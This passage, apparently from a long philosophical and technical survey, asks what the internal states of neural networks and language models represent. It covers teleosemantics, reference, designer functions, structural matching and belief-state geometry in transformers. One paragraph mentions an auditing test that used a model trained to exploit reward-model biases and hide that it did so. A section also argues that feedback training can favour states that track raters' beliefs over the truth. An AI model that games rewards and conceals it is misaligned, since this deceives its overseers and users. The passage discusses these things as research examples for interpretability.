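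The theory treats internal states in the same way. Suppose a state in the brains of ancestral frogs tended to occur when a fly was near and made the frog snap. Frogs with this state ate more and left more offspring, so the state exists today partly because it carried information about flies. Carrying that information is therefore its function, and flies are its content. If the state occurs when there is no fly, it fails to do what it was selected for and so misrepresents. A frog that snaps at a bee, for example, has made a mistake, because bees played no part in the state's success.

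Selection can happen through learning as well as biological evolution. Dretske emphasised an animal's own learning, and Shea counts both learning and natural selection as processes that stabilise useful behaviour. Shea thinks his account of representation applies equally well to deep neural networks.

A single connection in the vacuum cleaner's network shows how training could do the selecting. Suppose a neuron has the value h, the output is y = wh, and the correct steering command is t. With the loss (wh − t)² and a starting weight of w = 0, one training step changes the weight to

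w = 2ηth,

where η is the step size. Let h be 1 in the east half of the room and −1 in the west half, and let t be the same. Then th is always 1, so the weight grows until the output is right. If h instead depended on the colour of the carpet, which has nothing to do with where the robot should go, th would be 1 about half the time and −1 otherwise, and the changes would roughly cancel out. So the connection grows because the neuron carries information that helps with steering.

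*Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* notes that mutations in evolution are random, whereas training changes each weight in the direction that lowers the loss. This difference doesn't seem to matter for teleosemantics, because in both cases the information a state carries helps explain why the system has that state.

### Flies or small dark things

A frog will also snap at a small dark pellet that moves past it. This is a mistake if the frog's state stands for flies, but if it stands for small, dark, moving things, the frog has seen correctly, even though the pellet isn't food.

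The history of selection doesn't obviously show whether the state that makes a frog snap detects flies or small dark moving things. Suppose 95 of every 100 small dark things that moved past ancestral frogs were flies, each fly provided 10 units of energy, and each snap used 1. Frogs that snapped at all of them gained an average of 0.95 × 10 − 1 = 8.5 units per snap. The gain is the same whether we call the state a fly detector that is wrong 5% of the time or a detector of small dark moving things that is always right.

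Supporters of teleosemantics disagree about such cases. Millikan looks at what had to be true for the response to benefit the animal, which suggests that the state stands for flies, or for frog food. Neander's view depends on what the state was selected to respond to, which suggests small, dark, moving things. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* gives Neander's kind of answer for toads, while *Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics*, a 2026 conference abstract, gives "flies" as the standard answer for frogs.

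The same choice arises for the robot whose only window faces east. If the neuron responds to brightness, and brightness always goes with being in the east, training strengthens its connection just as much as if it responded to position. On Millikan's approach, the neuron stands for position, because turning avoids the sofa only if the robot is near it, however bright the image is. On Neander's approach, the neuron plausibly stands for brightness.

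Coelho Mollo and Millière consider such worries misguided if we treat theories of content as scientific explanations. That seems reasonable for the frog, since a biologist who knows what it eats and what makes it snap can explain its behaviour with either label. Their view is less reassuring for a language model, where the choice may be between "this statement is true" and "people will accept this statement".

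### Can a language model's states be about the world?

Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that some states of language models meet two conditions for referential grounding. They say that these states carry information about things in the world and that training selected them because they carry it.

They consider the first condition easy to meet. People wrote the training text, and its patterns reflect what they saw and did in the world. This link to the world is indirect, but so are many human ones. Most people know of enriched uranium only from what others have said or written, yet they can still think about it.

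The selection condition is harder to meet, because a language model first learns to predict the next token in a text, and success at this depends on the text and not directly on the world. So Coelho Mollo and Millière's main argument appeals to later training on human preferences. In their simplified example, judges compare pairs of answers and choose the one with more truth and fewer falsehoods. Training then makes the chosen answers more likely and the rejected ones less likely. Internal states that help the model produce true answers survive or grow stronger because of the information they carry, so they acquire the function of carrying it. The model can still make mistakes, because a state can fail to perform its function.

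Coelho Mollo and Millière argue more tentatively that next-token prediction is sometimes enough by itself. The same situation can be described in many ways, so a model with limited memory does better to keep track of the situation than to memorise the descriptions. Tic-tac-toe, for example, has roughly 100 sequences of moves for every board. Their own example is Othello-GPT. They think training selected its internal board because the board helped predict legal moves. They expect next-token prediction to be enough mainly in limited domains with strict rules, since ordinary conversation is much messier.

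This partly answers whether Othello-GPT's states stand for discs or for coloured lamps that follow the same rules. Training on Othello games seems to favour discs, but a computer program generated those games as random sequences, without anyone placing discs on a board. The training history leads back to the program's record of the board, so the network's states may be about positions in an abstract game rather than discs or lamps.

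Coelho Mollo and Millière also suggest that examples in a prompt can set up a task in which success depends on the world, such as matching colour names to colour codes. The experiment with rotated colours makes this less convincing, because the model did about as well when the names were wrong. The examples in the prompt, not the colours themselves, therefore determined what counted as success.

### True, or acceptable to the raters

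*Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* accepts teleosemantics but draws a different conclusion. It argues that after the first stage of training, a model's internal states represent only co-occurrence statistics, and that training on human feedback redirects them towards representing what people believe rather than the world.

Suppose raters judge 1,000 pairs of answers, each with one true and one false, and choose the false answer in 50 pairs because of a common misconception. A model that relies on a state tracking the truth would match the raters' choices in 950 pairs, while one that relies on a state tracking the raters' beliefs would match them in all 1,000. Training rewards matching the raters, so it favours the state that tracks their beliefs wherever those beliefs differ from the truth.

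This resembles the frog's problem, with true statements in place of flies and statements that raters accept in place of small dark things. But the sceptics have a better case here. A frog gets no food from a pellet, so Millikan can say that only flies explain the state's success, whereas a model that repeats the raters' misconception gets the full reward. For questions that raters usually judge correctly, the training history may not settle whether the model's state means "true" or "what raters believe", but for other questions it seems to favour the latter.

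*Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?* (2024) objects that people can change the training text and the feedback however they like, so nothing guarantees a link between the model and the world. Requiring a guarantee seems too strict, because pupils with honest teachers can think about uranium even though a teacher could lie to them about it. Feedback that doesn't depend on anyone's opinion, such as whether a program the model wrote runs, would provide a stronger link.

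Grindrod, quoted by Coelho Mollo and Millière, raises a different objection, that training on human feedback is a fairly minor step that adds little to what makes language models impressive, so it would be odd if it determined whether they have meaning. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that meaning and impressive performance are separate matters, since even very simple animals have states that represent things. This answers the objection as stated, but it also means that a model's abilities are poor evidence that its states have content in their sense.

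### Cameras and robot arms

Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that a camera or a body is neither necessary nor sufficient to solve the problem. CLIP learned to match images with captions, and it connects vectors for words to vectors for pictures. But training rewarded it only for correct matches. They doubt that this gave CLIP's states the function of tracking anything beyond what the matching required. In the robot system SayCan, a language model breaks instructions into steps and a separate controller moves the robot. The language model isn't trained on whether the robot succeeds, so its states gain no new functions from being connected to a body.

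Newer systems link perception and action more closely. In a blog post written after the paper's final version came out in 2026, Coelho Mollo and Millière discuss vision-language-action models such as Google's Gemini Robotics, which learn from images, language, the robot's joint positions and records of movements. They think that training selects at least some of these models' states because they help bring about a certain result in the world.

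The training determines how direct this link is. If a robot learns by copying recorded demonstrations, the loss measures how far its movements differ from the demonstrator's, not whether the cup ended up in the sink. The link to success then depends on the demonstrator, much as a chatbot's link to truth depends on its raters. If the robot also practises and training rewards it for moving the cup, what happens to the cup also helps determine which internal states training keeps.

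The same post warns that the contents may not match human concepts. Training may have selected a state for tracking something that helps with prediction or control but has no name in any human language. On the historical view, the state would still have content, but a probe for an existing human concept could miss it.

### Reference inherited from other speakers

A rival answer to the octopus argument is that words can refer without any such selection. According to Saul Kripke, a name refers to a person because someone once gave them that name and others passed it on. Someone who knows only that Feynman was a physicist can still talk about him, because their use of the name goes back through other speakers to Feynman. Millière and Buckner describe how Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen extend this account to language models, whose training text contains names that people used in the ordinary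 way.

Kripke also required speakers to intend to use a name for the same person it named for those they learned it from, and it's unclear whether a language model can intend anything. Steffen Koch replies that the model's design takes the place of this intention, since the model is built to continue existing patterns of use. Jessica Pepp drops the requirement, arguing that mechanical repetition can be enough to pass on reference. In *Language Models and Externalism*, Ostertag denies that a term's history generally explains what it refers to.

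*The outputs of LLMs are meaningless* argues that intentions are needed because one expression can refer to different things on different occasions. "Paris" can mean the city in France or the one in Texas, depending on which one the speaker has in mind. *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* agrees that a model's words are not links in a human chain of communication, but argues that they can still refer derivatively, through the intentions behind the model's design.

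Even if a model's words inherit their reference from human speakers, this explains the meaning of the words better than that of the model's activations. English speakers' use of "Paris" may settle that the word refers to the city in France when it appears in an answer. But it does not determine whether a direction in the model's activations that responds to "Paris" stands for the city, the word or French things in general, because nobody passed the direction on as a name for anything.

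### Functions from designers and users

*Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics* retains the idea that content depends on function but bases function on people's intentions instead of training. If people design, deploy or use a chatbot to answer factual questions, then answering them is its function, even if it was trained only to predict tokens. A component's function is whatever it does that contributes to this purpose. A component that contributes by carrying information about some fact misrepresents when it fails to carry that information.

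A component can have a function even if nobody knows that it exists. The abstract compares it to ancient Roman concrete, which lasts unusually well in seawater because some of its minerals form plate-like structures that resist cracking. The Romans knew nothing about these structures, but according to the abstract, forming them was the minerals' function because the Romans wanted durable concrete.

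The proposal suits much interpretability research, which mostly tries to explain how a network does what people now use it for. The proposal also makes a network's content depend on how people use it. If someone used the vacuum cleaner's network to estimate how sunny a room is, a state that had stood for position might come to stand for brightness, even if the weights stayed the same.

A more serious problem is that researchers often want to understand states that don't serve the intended purpose. The NLA auditing test, for example, used a model trained to exploit the biases of reward models and to hide that it did so. A state that tracks those biases doesn't help the model answer users' questions, so it seems to have no function of this kind and therefore no content. But an auditor wants to know its content. On the historical view, the state can have content because training selected it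 for tracking the biases.

### Reference from matching structures

A third rival account is based on world models. The distances between a model's vectors for many words may match the distances between vectors from images or from another language, even though the vector for "dog" doesn't itself resemble a dog. Søgaard (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Semantics?*, cites work that used such matches to pair words across languages without a dictionary. He thinks this is hard to explain if models learn only how words in a single language relate to each other.

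A structure's shape determines whether it can be matched in only one way. Three points at distances of 1, 2 and 2.5 from each other can be matched to a copy with the same distances in only one way. If all three distances are equal, there are six ways, and the structure alone can't determine which is right. Real vocabularies are much less symmetrical, but the rotated colours showed that a model can fit a structure to the wrong names.

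Even a unique match connects one set of representations only to another set, such as vectors computed from photographs. Søgaard calls this weak referential semantics, and reserves "strong" for reference to the world itself. Millière and Buckner add that matching structures are easy to find, so a match can ground content only if the system's success depends on it. Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, asks what it would take for models that process only text to represent the world through such matches.

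Søgaard combines the approaches. He thinks a world model is a natural basis for concepts such as colours, while chains of communication are better suited to proper names.

### A duplicate with no past

Davidson imagined lightning striking a swamp and, by chance, producing an exact copy of a man. Coelho Mollo and Millière describe a similar case for networks, in which an untrained language model's random starting weights happen to be exactly the same as those of a normally trained model. The two models give the same answers to every prompt, and every probe and intervention gives the same result on both.

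Coelho Mollo and Millière hold that the duplicate's states represent nothing. No event in the world helped produce them, and nothing selected them, so they have no functions. If the duplicate answers "Paris" when asked for the capital of France, the answer is correct or incorrect only as people interpret it. They add that even a little further training would begin to give its states functions.

The other theories generally lead to a different conclusion. An interpretationist attributes the same beliefs to both models because they behave the same way. If content depends only on causal role inside the network, the two models' states have the same content. If functions come from users, the duplicate's states can acquire content as soon as someone starts using the duplicate to answer questions.

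Supporters of the historical view can reply that it explains a difference the other views miss. The trained model's states match the world because training kept what worked, while the duplicate's match it by luck. That difference is real, but once the duplicate exists, the same internal process explains both models' correct answers, and there is no reason to expect the duplicate to become less accurate. A network's history seems to add little to a full account of its workings when the goal is to explain or predict what it does now.

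Søgaard gives a more realistic version of the objection, in which a model is already so good that training on human feedback leaves its weights unchanged. If only such feedback can ground reference, the model refers to things in the world after this training, but an identical backup made just before it does not. Søgaard considers this absurd, given how often people copy and back up models. Coelho Mollo and Millière can partly avoid this result, because they allow that the first stage of training may already ground some states. They still accept that the states of two identical models can represent different things if the models have different histories.

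### Reading weights without training records

If the historical view is right, someone who has only a network's weights cannot be sure what its states mean, however carefully they test the network. It may not be possible to tell from the weights which history produced them, and different histories can give the same states different meanings. The weights must have some history, because a large model that works well will not have arisen by chance. Even a tiny network with 100 weights of 16 bits each has 2¹⁶⁰⁰, or about 10⁴⁸¹, possible settings.

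The robot turns the wrong way in the wardrobe corner because its activation there is the same as near the bookcase. If the wardrobe arrived after training, then training selected that activation only for its use near the bookcase, and its appearance in the corner is an error. If the wardrobe was there during training and turning that way was right then, perhaps because the door opened on the other side, training may have selected the activation for use in both places. The weights could be the same in both cases, so someone would have to look at the training images to tell which is true.

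Training records are useful even to people who reject the historical theory of content. When an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 answered English prompts in Russian, badly translated training examples helped explain why. In *How a model got its weights*, Trott argues more broadly for studying how a model's weights develop during training. Copies of the weights saved along the way could show, for instance, whether a state first appeared when the model learned to answer correctly or only when it learned to please its raters.

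## Meaning from how states change over time

On a dynamical view, a state gets its content from which states lead to it, which states it leads to, and how new inputs change that path. The network's update rule determines these transitions. The rule describes how activations change while a trained network runs, not how training changes the weights, so researchers can study it without the training records.

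This view can help when two contents fit a state equally well under other theories. For example, the vacuum cleaner has a state that rises with both distance east and brightness. Suppose the network feeds its own activation back in, and the robot drives west at half a metre per second for two seconds with its lens covered. If the state stands for position, its value should fall gradually by the amount that corresponds to one metre, even though no new image arrives. If it stands for brightness, its value should drop at once and stay low.

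The idea builds on the work of the philosopher Tim van Gelder, who argued in the 1990s that cognitive systems are better understood as dynamical systems than as computers. His main example was James Watt's governor for steam engines. The engine spins a pair of weighted arms. As it speeds up, the arms rise and close the valve that feeds it steam, so the engine's speed and the arms continuously affect each other. Van Gelder concluded that the equations linking the two explain the governor, and that saying the arms "represent" the speed adds nothing. The dynamical view of content keeps his focus on equations but uses them to say what a state represents.

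The view is close to the causal role theory, since a state's effects on later states are part of its causal role. But most tests of causal role follow a single input to a single output. In the face-matching network, for example, researchers overwrite one variable and check the answer. On the dynamical view, two states can have the same effect on the next output and still differ in content, because they lead to different later states. The stronger version of this view claims that the update rule is enough to determine a state's content. Shea takes the more moderate position that internal processes are one ingredient of representation, along with exploitable relations to the world and a function. He describes computation in brains as taking place between attractors (patterns towards which activity settles) or other regions of activation space.

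### Beliefs about a hidden state

The best-developed research on this question studies networks that predict sequences. A sequence might come from a hidden Markov model, such as a machine that prints a 0 or a 1 at each step and is always in one of two hidden states, A or B. In state A it prints 1 with probability 0.8, and in state B with probability 0.3. After each symbol it stays in the same state with probability 0.9 and otherwise switches.

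An observer knows these numbers but sees only the symbols, and starts out giving A a probability of 0.5. If the first symbol is a 1, the probability of A rises to

0.5 × 0.8 / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 0.727.

The machine may then switch, so the probability that it is in A for the next symbol is 0.727 × 0.9 + 0.273 × 0.1 = 0.682. A second 1 raises the probability to 0.851, and the possible switch lowers it to 0.781. If a 0 comes next, the probability falls to 0.504 after the possible switch. The same three symbols in the order 0, 1, 1 give 0.685. Recent symbols count for more because the machine has had less time to switch since it printed them.

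These probabilities are the observer's belief state. With more hidden states, the belief is a list η with one probability for each. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, give the general update after a symbol x:

η′ = ηT⁽ˣ⁾ / (ηT⁽ˣ⁾**1**).

Entry (i, j) of the table T⁽ˣ⁾ is the probability that the machine, starting in state i, prints x and moves to state j. Multiplying ηT⁽ˣ⁾ by **1**, a column of ones, adds up its entries, so dividing by the result makes the new probabilities sum to 1. For the two-state machine, T⁽¹⁾ has the rows (0.72, 0.08) and (0.03, 0.27). If η = (0.5, 0.5), then ηT⁽¹⁾ = (0.375, 0.175). These entries sum to 0.55, and dividing by 0.55 gives (0.682, 0.318).

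The observer can forget the symbols and keep only the belief, because the belief contains everything in the past that helps predict the future. A network trained to predict the next symbol might therefore learn to encode something similar. On the dynamical view, an activation would stand for the probability of A if it rises from 0.5 to 0.682 to 0.781 as two 1s arrive, then falls to 0.504 after a 0, and follows the probability in the same way for any other sequence.

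### The predicted shape inside a transformer

Shai and colleagues tested this on transformers, the kind of network behind most language models. They used a process called Mess3, which has three hidden states and three symbols. A belief about three states can be plotted as a point in a triangle, where each corner stands for certainty about one state. For Mess3, the beliefs an observer can reach form a fractal, a pattern that repeats at smaller and smaller scales.

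The researchers trained a small transformer to predict the next symbol, without showing it the hidden states. Then they fitted a linear map from its activations (64 numbers each) to the correct beliefs. The fractal appeared in a two-dimensional plane of the activation space, and it emerged gradually during training. It was still there when they fitted the map on only 20% of the data and plotted the rest. When they shuffled the beliefs so that each was paired with the wrong sequence, the map sent every activation to the middle of the triangle.

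In the two-state machine, as in the Mess3 result, a probe can't distinguish the belief from the next-symbol probability. If b is the probability of A, the probability that the next symbol is a 1 is 0.3 + 0.5b, so anything that encodes the next-symbol probability also encodes the belief.

In other processes, two observers can make the same prediction about the next symbol but different predictions about later ones. In one example from Shai and colleagues, a process prints 0, then 1, then a random symbol, and repeats. An observer who joins at an unknown point and sees 0, 1 knows that a random symbol is next and that a 0 will follow it. An observer who sees 1, 0 cannot yet tell where in the cycle the process is. Both should give a probability of 0.5 that the next symbol is a 1. For the symbol after that, the first observer should give a 1 a probability of 0, and the second should give it 0.75.

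Shai and colleagues trained a transformer on a process in which many different belief states give the same next-symbol prediction. The process generates two random bits, then a third bit that indicates whether they differ. An observer can be in 36 belief states. The distances between the network's representations of these states closely matched the distances between the beliefs (R² = 0.95), and matched the distances between next-symbol predictions much less well (R² = 0.31). So the network kept distinctions that make no difference to the next symbol, which are useful because they can affect its later predictions.

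The 36 states showed up clearly only in the activations of all layers taken together, not in any single layer. Shai and colleagues explain that the last layer can drop distinctions that don't affect the next symbol. They also mention a transformer with hand-set weights that predicts this process perfectly without representing the beliefs linearly. Good prediction therefore doesn't guarantee that a linear probe will find the beliefs.

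### Matching the rule without running it

According to the blog post that first described the work, also called *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, the experiments tested only whether the beliefs were present in the network, not whether the network updates them. The post describes belief updating as an input-driven dynamical system, in which each new symbol determines where the belief moves next.

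Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, looked at how a transformer with a single layer computes the beliefs for Mess3. Such a network processes all positions in parallel, so it can't pass a finished belief from one symbol to the next. Instead, its attention heads start from the average belief π and add a separate correction for each symbol seen so far:

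r = π + Σₛ [Pr(S | zₛ) − π],

where S is the current hidden state and zₛ is the symbol at position s. The corrections for older symbols are smaller.

In the two-state machine, a 1 just before the present adds 0.182 to this sum, and a 1 in the step before that adds 0.8 times as much, or 0.145. After two 1s the sum is 0.827, while the correct belief is 0.781. After four 1s the sum is 1.04, which is too large to be a probability, while the correct belief is 0.841. In the trained transformers, the activations after the attention step did form a different fractal from the one that the correct beliefs form. For a middle range of settings of Mess3, that fractal closely matched the one this kind of sum produces. The next part of the layer then reshaped it to match the correct beliefs.

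*Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs* (2026) gives a theoretical construction for deeper transformers that combines the updates in a tree, first in pairs and then in pairs of pairs, so even this network wouldn't go through the beliefs one after another. The depth needed grows only with the logarithm of the sequence's length, so about a thousand updates would take roughly ten rounds.

In the single-layer transformer, the final activations at successive positions change as the beliefs should, but none of them produces the next. This is a problem for a strict version of the dynamical view, in which a state's content depends on where it actually leads, because these activations would then have no such content. A looser version requires only that the series of states match the rule. The activations meet that requirement, but the rule then describes a pattern in the states without describing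 what causes them. Recurrent networks avoid the problem because they compute each state from the one before. Riechers, Elliott and Shai (2025), in *Neural networks leverage nominally quantum and post-quantum representations*, found essentially the same geometry in recurrent networks and transformers, so we can't tell from the geometry alone which kind of process produced it.

*Markovian Circuit Tracing* (Abdullah X, 2026), a small study, tried to recover the rule itself. It trained two-layer transformers on processes with four hidden states, and they learned to predict almost as well as an ideal observer. Probes recovered the beliefs with an R² between 0.78 and 0.93. However, probes on an untrained transformer of the same design did about as well, and so did probes that saw only the last four symbols. When a few recent symbols largely determine the belief, a probe can compute it from almost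 any activation that preserves those symbols. Riechers and colleagues found that untrained networks did badly on their processes, so the size of this problem seems to depend on the process.

The study then sorted the activations into four groups and counted how often each group followed each other group. It compared these frequencies with the true probabilities of moving between hidden states, using a mismatch score that is zero for a perfect fit. When the symbols revealed the hidden state fairly clearly, the mismatch was 0.114 for trained networks and 0.120 for untrained ones, compared with 0.379 when the group labels were shuffled. When the symbols were less revealing, training lowered the mismatch from 0.271 to 0.221. When the symbols revealed very little, the trained networks scored 0.360, no better than random labels, though they still predicted almost perfectly.

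The last result makes sense if the symbols carry little information about the hidden state. Even a good observer is then never close to certain which state the machine is in, so its beliefs don't fall into four groups. A network can follow the observer's rule for updating beliefs without containing anything that jumps between hidden states as the machine does.

### Larger models and more natural text

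The networks in Shai and colleagues' 2024 study were tiny, each trained on a single artificial process. Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, asked whether ordinary language models form such beliefs about a process that first appears in the prompt. They gave six open language models 20,000-letter sequences, with stretches such as "F Q V F Q", generated by 40 hidden Markov models. The language model has to work out the process from the sequence and keep track of the process's hidden state.

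Linear probes recovered the beliefs with a peak R² between 0.83 and 0.99. For two of the four families of process, they did better than is possible from the correct next-letter probabilities alone. But some of this accuracy didn't require longer-range structure in the sequences, because in three of the four families probes also scored surprisingly well when each letter depended at most on the one before it. The probes' advantage on the full sequences over these simpler ones tended to be larger where the theory predicted it would be, which is more telling than the high scores themselves.

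Balcells and colleagues also replaced the belief at the last ten positions of a sequence with a different one. When they did this in the last third of the layers, the models' predictions changed to fit the new belief about as accurately as the unedited models' predictions fit the original. Inserting a random belief instead did not move the predictions towards the same target.

Beliefs contain the next-letter probabilities, so these edits might have worked only by changing those probabilities. The researchers therefore also steered beliefs in directions that left the next-letter probabilities unchanged. Later layers carried the altered beliefs, but it is unclear whether this affects predictions beyond the next letter. That is the most important question for the dynamical view, because two beliefs that agree about the next letter differ only in the later beliefs and predictions they lead to.

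The hidden states behind ordinary text are unknown, so Jerpelea (2026), in *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, added a known hidden variable. As a language model wrote natural-looking text, Jerpelea steered it at every token along one of eight sparse autoencoder directions, chosen to be unrelated to each other. The active direction stayed the same with probability 0.95 and otherwise changed to one of its two neighbours on an imaginary ring. Jerpelea then trained a smaller transformer on this text alone.

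A probe recovered the ideal observer's beliefs from the new network only moderately well, with an R² of 0.49. A comparison network, trained on text in which the direction could jump to any of the other seven, reached 0.41. The two networks differed more clearly in how they arranged the eight states, which Jerpelea examined by averaging the activations for each state. Averages over the whole text could form a ring by accident, since activations just after a switch may still carry traces of a neighbouring state, so Jerpelea's final test used only tokens from before the first switch. Of the 2,520 possible ring orders, the true one fitted the new network's averages best, though it accounted for only 38% of the differences between them, while in the comparison network the true order did not stand out from the others.

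This is good evidence that an update rule in the data can shape how a network represents a concept. The eight directions were unrelated before Jerpelea linked them, so their arrangement on a ring must have come from the rule.

Beliefs about states are much harder to find when researchers did not deliberately put those states in the data. *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (Levinson, 2026) searched Google's language model Gemma-2-9B for groups of dictionary items whose joint activity forms a triangle or a similar shape. If such a shape encodes a belief, a point's position in it should predict the next token better than any single item does. Five of 13 candidate groups passed at least one version of this test, and none of three random groups did. Steering supported only one of the five. That group seemed to track whether a text was in the first, second or third person, but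 its steering score of 0.419 was not far above the best random group's 0.358. Levinson calls the findings preliminary.

### Separate beliefs about separate things

A text usually has many hidden variables. For five independent processes with three hidden states each, a single belief about all of them covers 3⁵ = 243 combinations and takes 242 numbers to describe. Five separate beliefs take two numbers each, or ten in total. In *Transformers learn factored representations* (Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues, 2026), transformers trained on five such processes used about ten dimensions, with a separate subspace for each process, even though each token was a single symbol with no visible division into five parts. When the processes were not quite independent, the networks still learned separate beliefs first, although this made them somewhat less accurate.

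*Beliefs in feedback* (Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues, 2026) extended this to two agents that react to each other, where an "agent" is any simple machine with a memory, inputs and outputs. A transformer trained on their exchanges encoded separate beliefs about the state of each agent. When the researchers replaced its belief about one agent, they removed about 98% of the mismatch between the transformer's predictions and those an ideal observer would make from the new belief. Some other processes were harder to steer this way.

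Ehrlich and colleagues also prove that two machines reacting to each other could have produced any pair of sequences. Even a record of wet and dry days in two towns can be described this way, though neither town responds to the other. The network's separate beliefs show that it is efficient to treat the data as having two parts, but not what those parts are, so they aren't enough to conclude that the network has the concept of two agents.

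### Beliefs about hidden states or about future symbols

The same gap appears with a single process. Shai and colleagues (2024) point out that infinitely many hidden Markov models can generate the same sequences. For instance, one could split state A of the two-state machine into two states that print 1 equally often and are equally likely to switch to B. The symbols would be just as likely as before, so a network trained on them would be no different. Shai and colleagues expect networks to represent beliefs about the smallest model that generates the data. That is a sensible guide to what training will produce, but the machine that printed the symbols may not be the smallest one that could have.

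Riechers and colleagues describe a harder case, the Bloch Walk process. No hidden Markov model with a finite number of states can generate its sequences, but a mathematical model of a single quantum bit can. Transformers and recurrent networks trained on the process, using ordinary computers, developed the flat disc geometry that the quantum model predicts. A point on the disc determines the probability of every possible future sequence, but it isn't a list of probabilities for a finite set of hidden states.

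For this reason, Riechers and colleagues caution that what they call a belief state always corresponds to a belief about the future of the sequence, but not always to probabilities of hidden states. The update rule is therefore better evidence that a belief state means "these symbols are likely to follow" than that it means "the machine is probably in state A". For a language model, the first kind of content is about text, and the update rule alone doesn't show that the model also tracks the situation the text describes.

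Symmetry can also prevent the transitions alone from identifying the states. In the two-state machine, A and B are equally likely to switch, so swapping their names leaves the switching rule unchanged. They differ only in their chance of printing a 1. Jerpelea's ring has 16 such symmetries, since it has eight rotations, each with or without a flip. Its transitions determine which states are neighbours, but identifying each state requires knowing which words it makes more likely.

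An update rule, like the rest of a network's workings, doesn't determine what counts as an error. If an activation goes from 0.5 to 0.75 after a 1, that is a mistake only if the activation is about this particular machine, for which the correct value is 0.682.

### One equation for a cloud and a speed

A simpler system shows how little an update rule can say about content. Suppose a state Z changes according to

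dZ/dt = −Z²,

which means that it falls quickly when it is large and slowly when it is small. Starting from 1, its value is 1/2 after one second, 1/3 after two and 1/4 after three.

Z could describe a cloud of drifting particles. The variance of their positions, which measures how spread out they are, grows by the same amount every second. In suitable units the variance is 1, 2, 3 and 4, so if Z is its inverse, Z is 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4. Z could equally be the speed of a puck slowed by air resistance that grows with the square of its speed. In suitable units, that speed takes the same values. An intervention wouldn't distinguish the two, because if someone resets Z to 1/2, it will be 1/3 a second later in either case.

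The problem gets worse if we allow other units of measurement. If dZ/dt = −Z², then u = 1/Z obeys du/dt = 1, which is the equation of a clock. A cooling cup of coffee follows dW/dt = −W, where W is how much warmer it is than the room, but −1/ln W obeys dZ/dt = −Z² exactly, as long as W is between 0 and 1. If the translations between a network's states and the world can be complicated enough, a match between two update rules proves very little, just as Sutter and colleagues found for matches between networks and algorithms. A rule with more structure is harder to match by accident. For example, few things other than beliefs about Mess3 would trace out its fractal in response to the same symbols.

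Chung, Mohan and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering interpretable low-dimensional dynamics using maximum entropy*, present a method that supplies some of what is missing. Their program, Edwin, takes a table of how some quantity is distributed at each moment, such as the share of particles at each position. It approximates the table with a few hidden coordinates. With only one, the formula is

p(x,t) ∝ exp(−Z(t)Y(x)),

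where Z depends on time and Y on the observed quantity x. The program looks for a short equation for how Z changes and, at the same time, a short equation that links Y to x. It does this by starting from a list of candidate terms and dropping those that contribute too little.

For a simulated cloud of particles in two dimensions, Edwin found that dZ/dt was proportional to −Z² and that Y was about 3.21x₁² + 3.35x₂², where x₁ and x₂ are the coordinates of a position. So Z multiplies the squared distance from the centre, as the inverse variance does in the formula for a bell curve. For simulated particles that stick together in clusters, Edwin found the same equation for Z, but Y was proportional to k, the number of particles in a cluster. Here Z describes how quickly clusters become rarer as they get larger. Because the two systems have the same equation for Z, only the equation for Y shows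 that their states mean different things. For the puck, the equivalent of the equation for Y would be that its position changes by Z every second.

Chung and colleagues compare Edwin with a method that learns an equation for the hidden coordinates but no equation linking them to observed quantities. The scale and even the sign of that method's coordinates are arbitrary, and different runs gave qualitatively different equations. Edwin's results were much more consistent.

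According to Chung and colleagues, the two equations together identify Z unambiguously as the inverse variance, which is true once we know what x is. The researchers provide the coordinates with the data, so Edwin doesn't discover that x₁ and x₂ are positions. If the same table recorded how far two exam marks were from their averages, the program would find the same equations, and Z would describe the spread of the marks.

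## How learned dynamics differ from those fixed by physical law

A pendulum and a network that predicts a pendulum both move from one state to the next by a rule. For a frictionless pendulum of length 1, the rule is

dθ/dt = ω, dω/dt = −g sin θ,

where θ is the angle from the vertical, ω is how fast the angle changes and g is the strength of gravity. The energy per unit of mass is E = ½ω² − g cos θ. Its rate of change is ω(−g sin θ) + (g sin θ)ω = 0, so the energy stays constant. A network's rule comes from training, and it can agree closely with the pendulum's without being the same kind of thing.

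### Laws and learned rules

The physical law for a pendulum holds at every angle, including angles nobody has measured, whereas a learned rule fits its training data and may fail elsewhere. Suppose g = 1 and a very simple model learns dω/dt = −kθ from swings of up to 0.5 radians (about 29 degrees). The best k is about 0.975, and the model is never off by more than 2.5% within this range. At 2 radians, however, it gives dω/dt = −1.95, when the correct value is −0.91. For a pendulum balanced upright, it gives −3.06 instead of 0.

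Physicists' formulas can fail in the same way. Textbooks use −gθ for the acceleration of a pendulum in small swings, but the formula becomes inaccurate for larger ones. Newton's theory of gravity gets the orbit of Mercury slightly wrong. So the contrast is between how nature behaves and any description of it, including a trained network.

A network that predicts a pendulum's motion can be wrong even when it follows its own update rule perfectly. It might predict a swing that never happens, and the error only appears when someone compares the prediction with the pendulum. The pendulum's own motion can't be wrong in this way. If it differs from the formula, the formula is wrong or leaves something out, such as friction.

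A learned rule depends on the training data, the objective and the architecture, and sometimes on how people run the model. Zhu and Zhang (2026), in *MultiEcho*, treat trained models as small worlds with their own laws. They changed one physical parameter at a time, such as how fast heat spreads, in simulated videos and recorded how each model's output changed. With an empty prompt, they could recover the parameter from a frame made by the video generator Cosmos3-Nano with a median R² of 0.776. With a description of the scene and a setting that makes the model follow the prompt more closely, R² fell to 0.530, whereas describing a real scene doesn't change how heat spreads in it.

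Zhu and Zhang also found responses that were regular but physically wrong. In LeWM, a small model, three reference cases were enough to predict quite well how the output would respond to other rates of heat spreading. Yet the errors in LeWM's predicted effects were about as large as the true effects. Similarly, *WMEval* (2026), which tests interactive models on a racing game and a billiards game, found that the models generate motion that responds to the player more easily than they get momentum and energy right.

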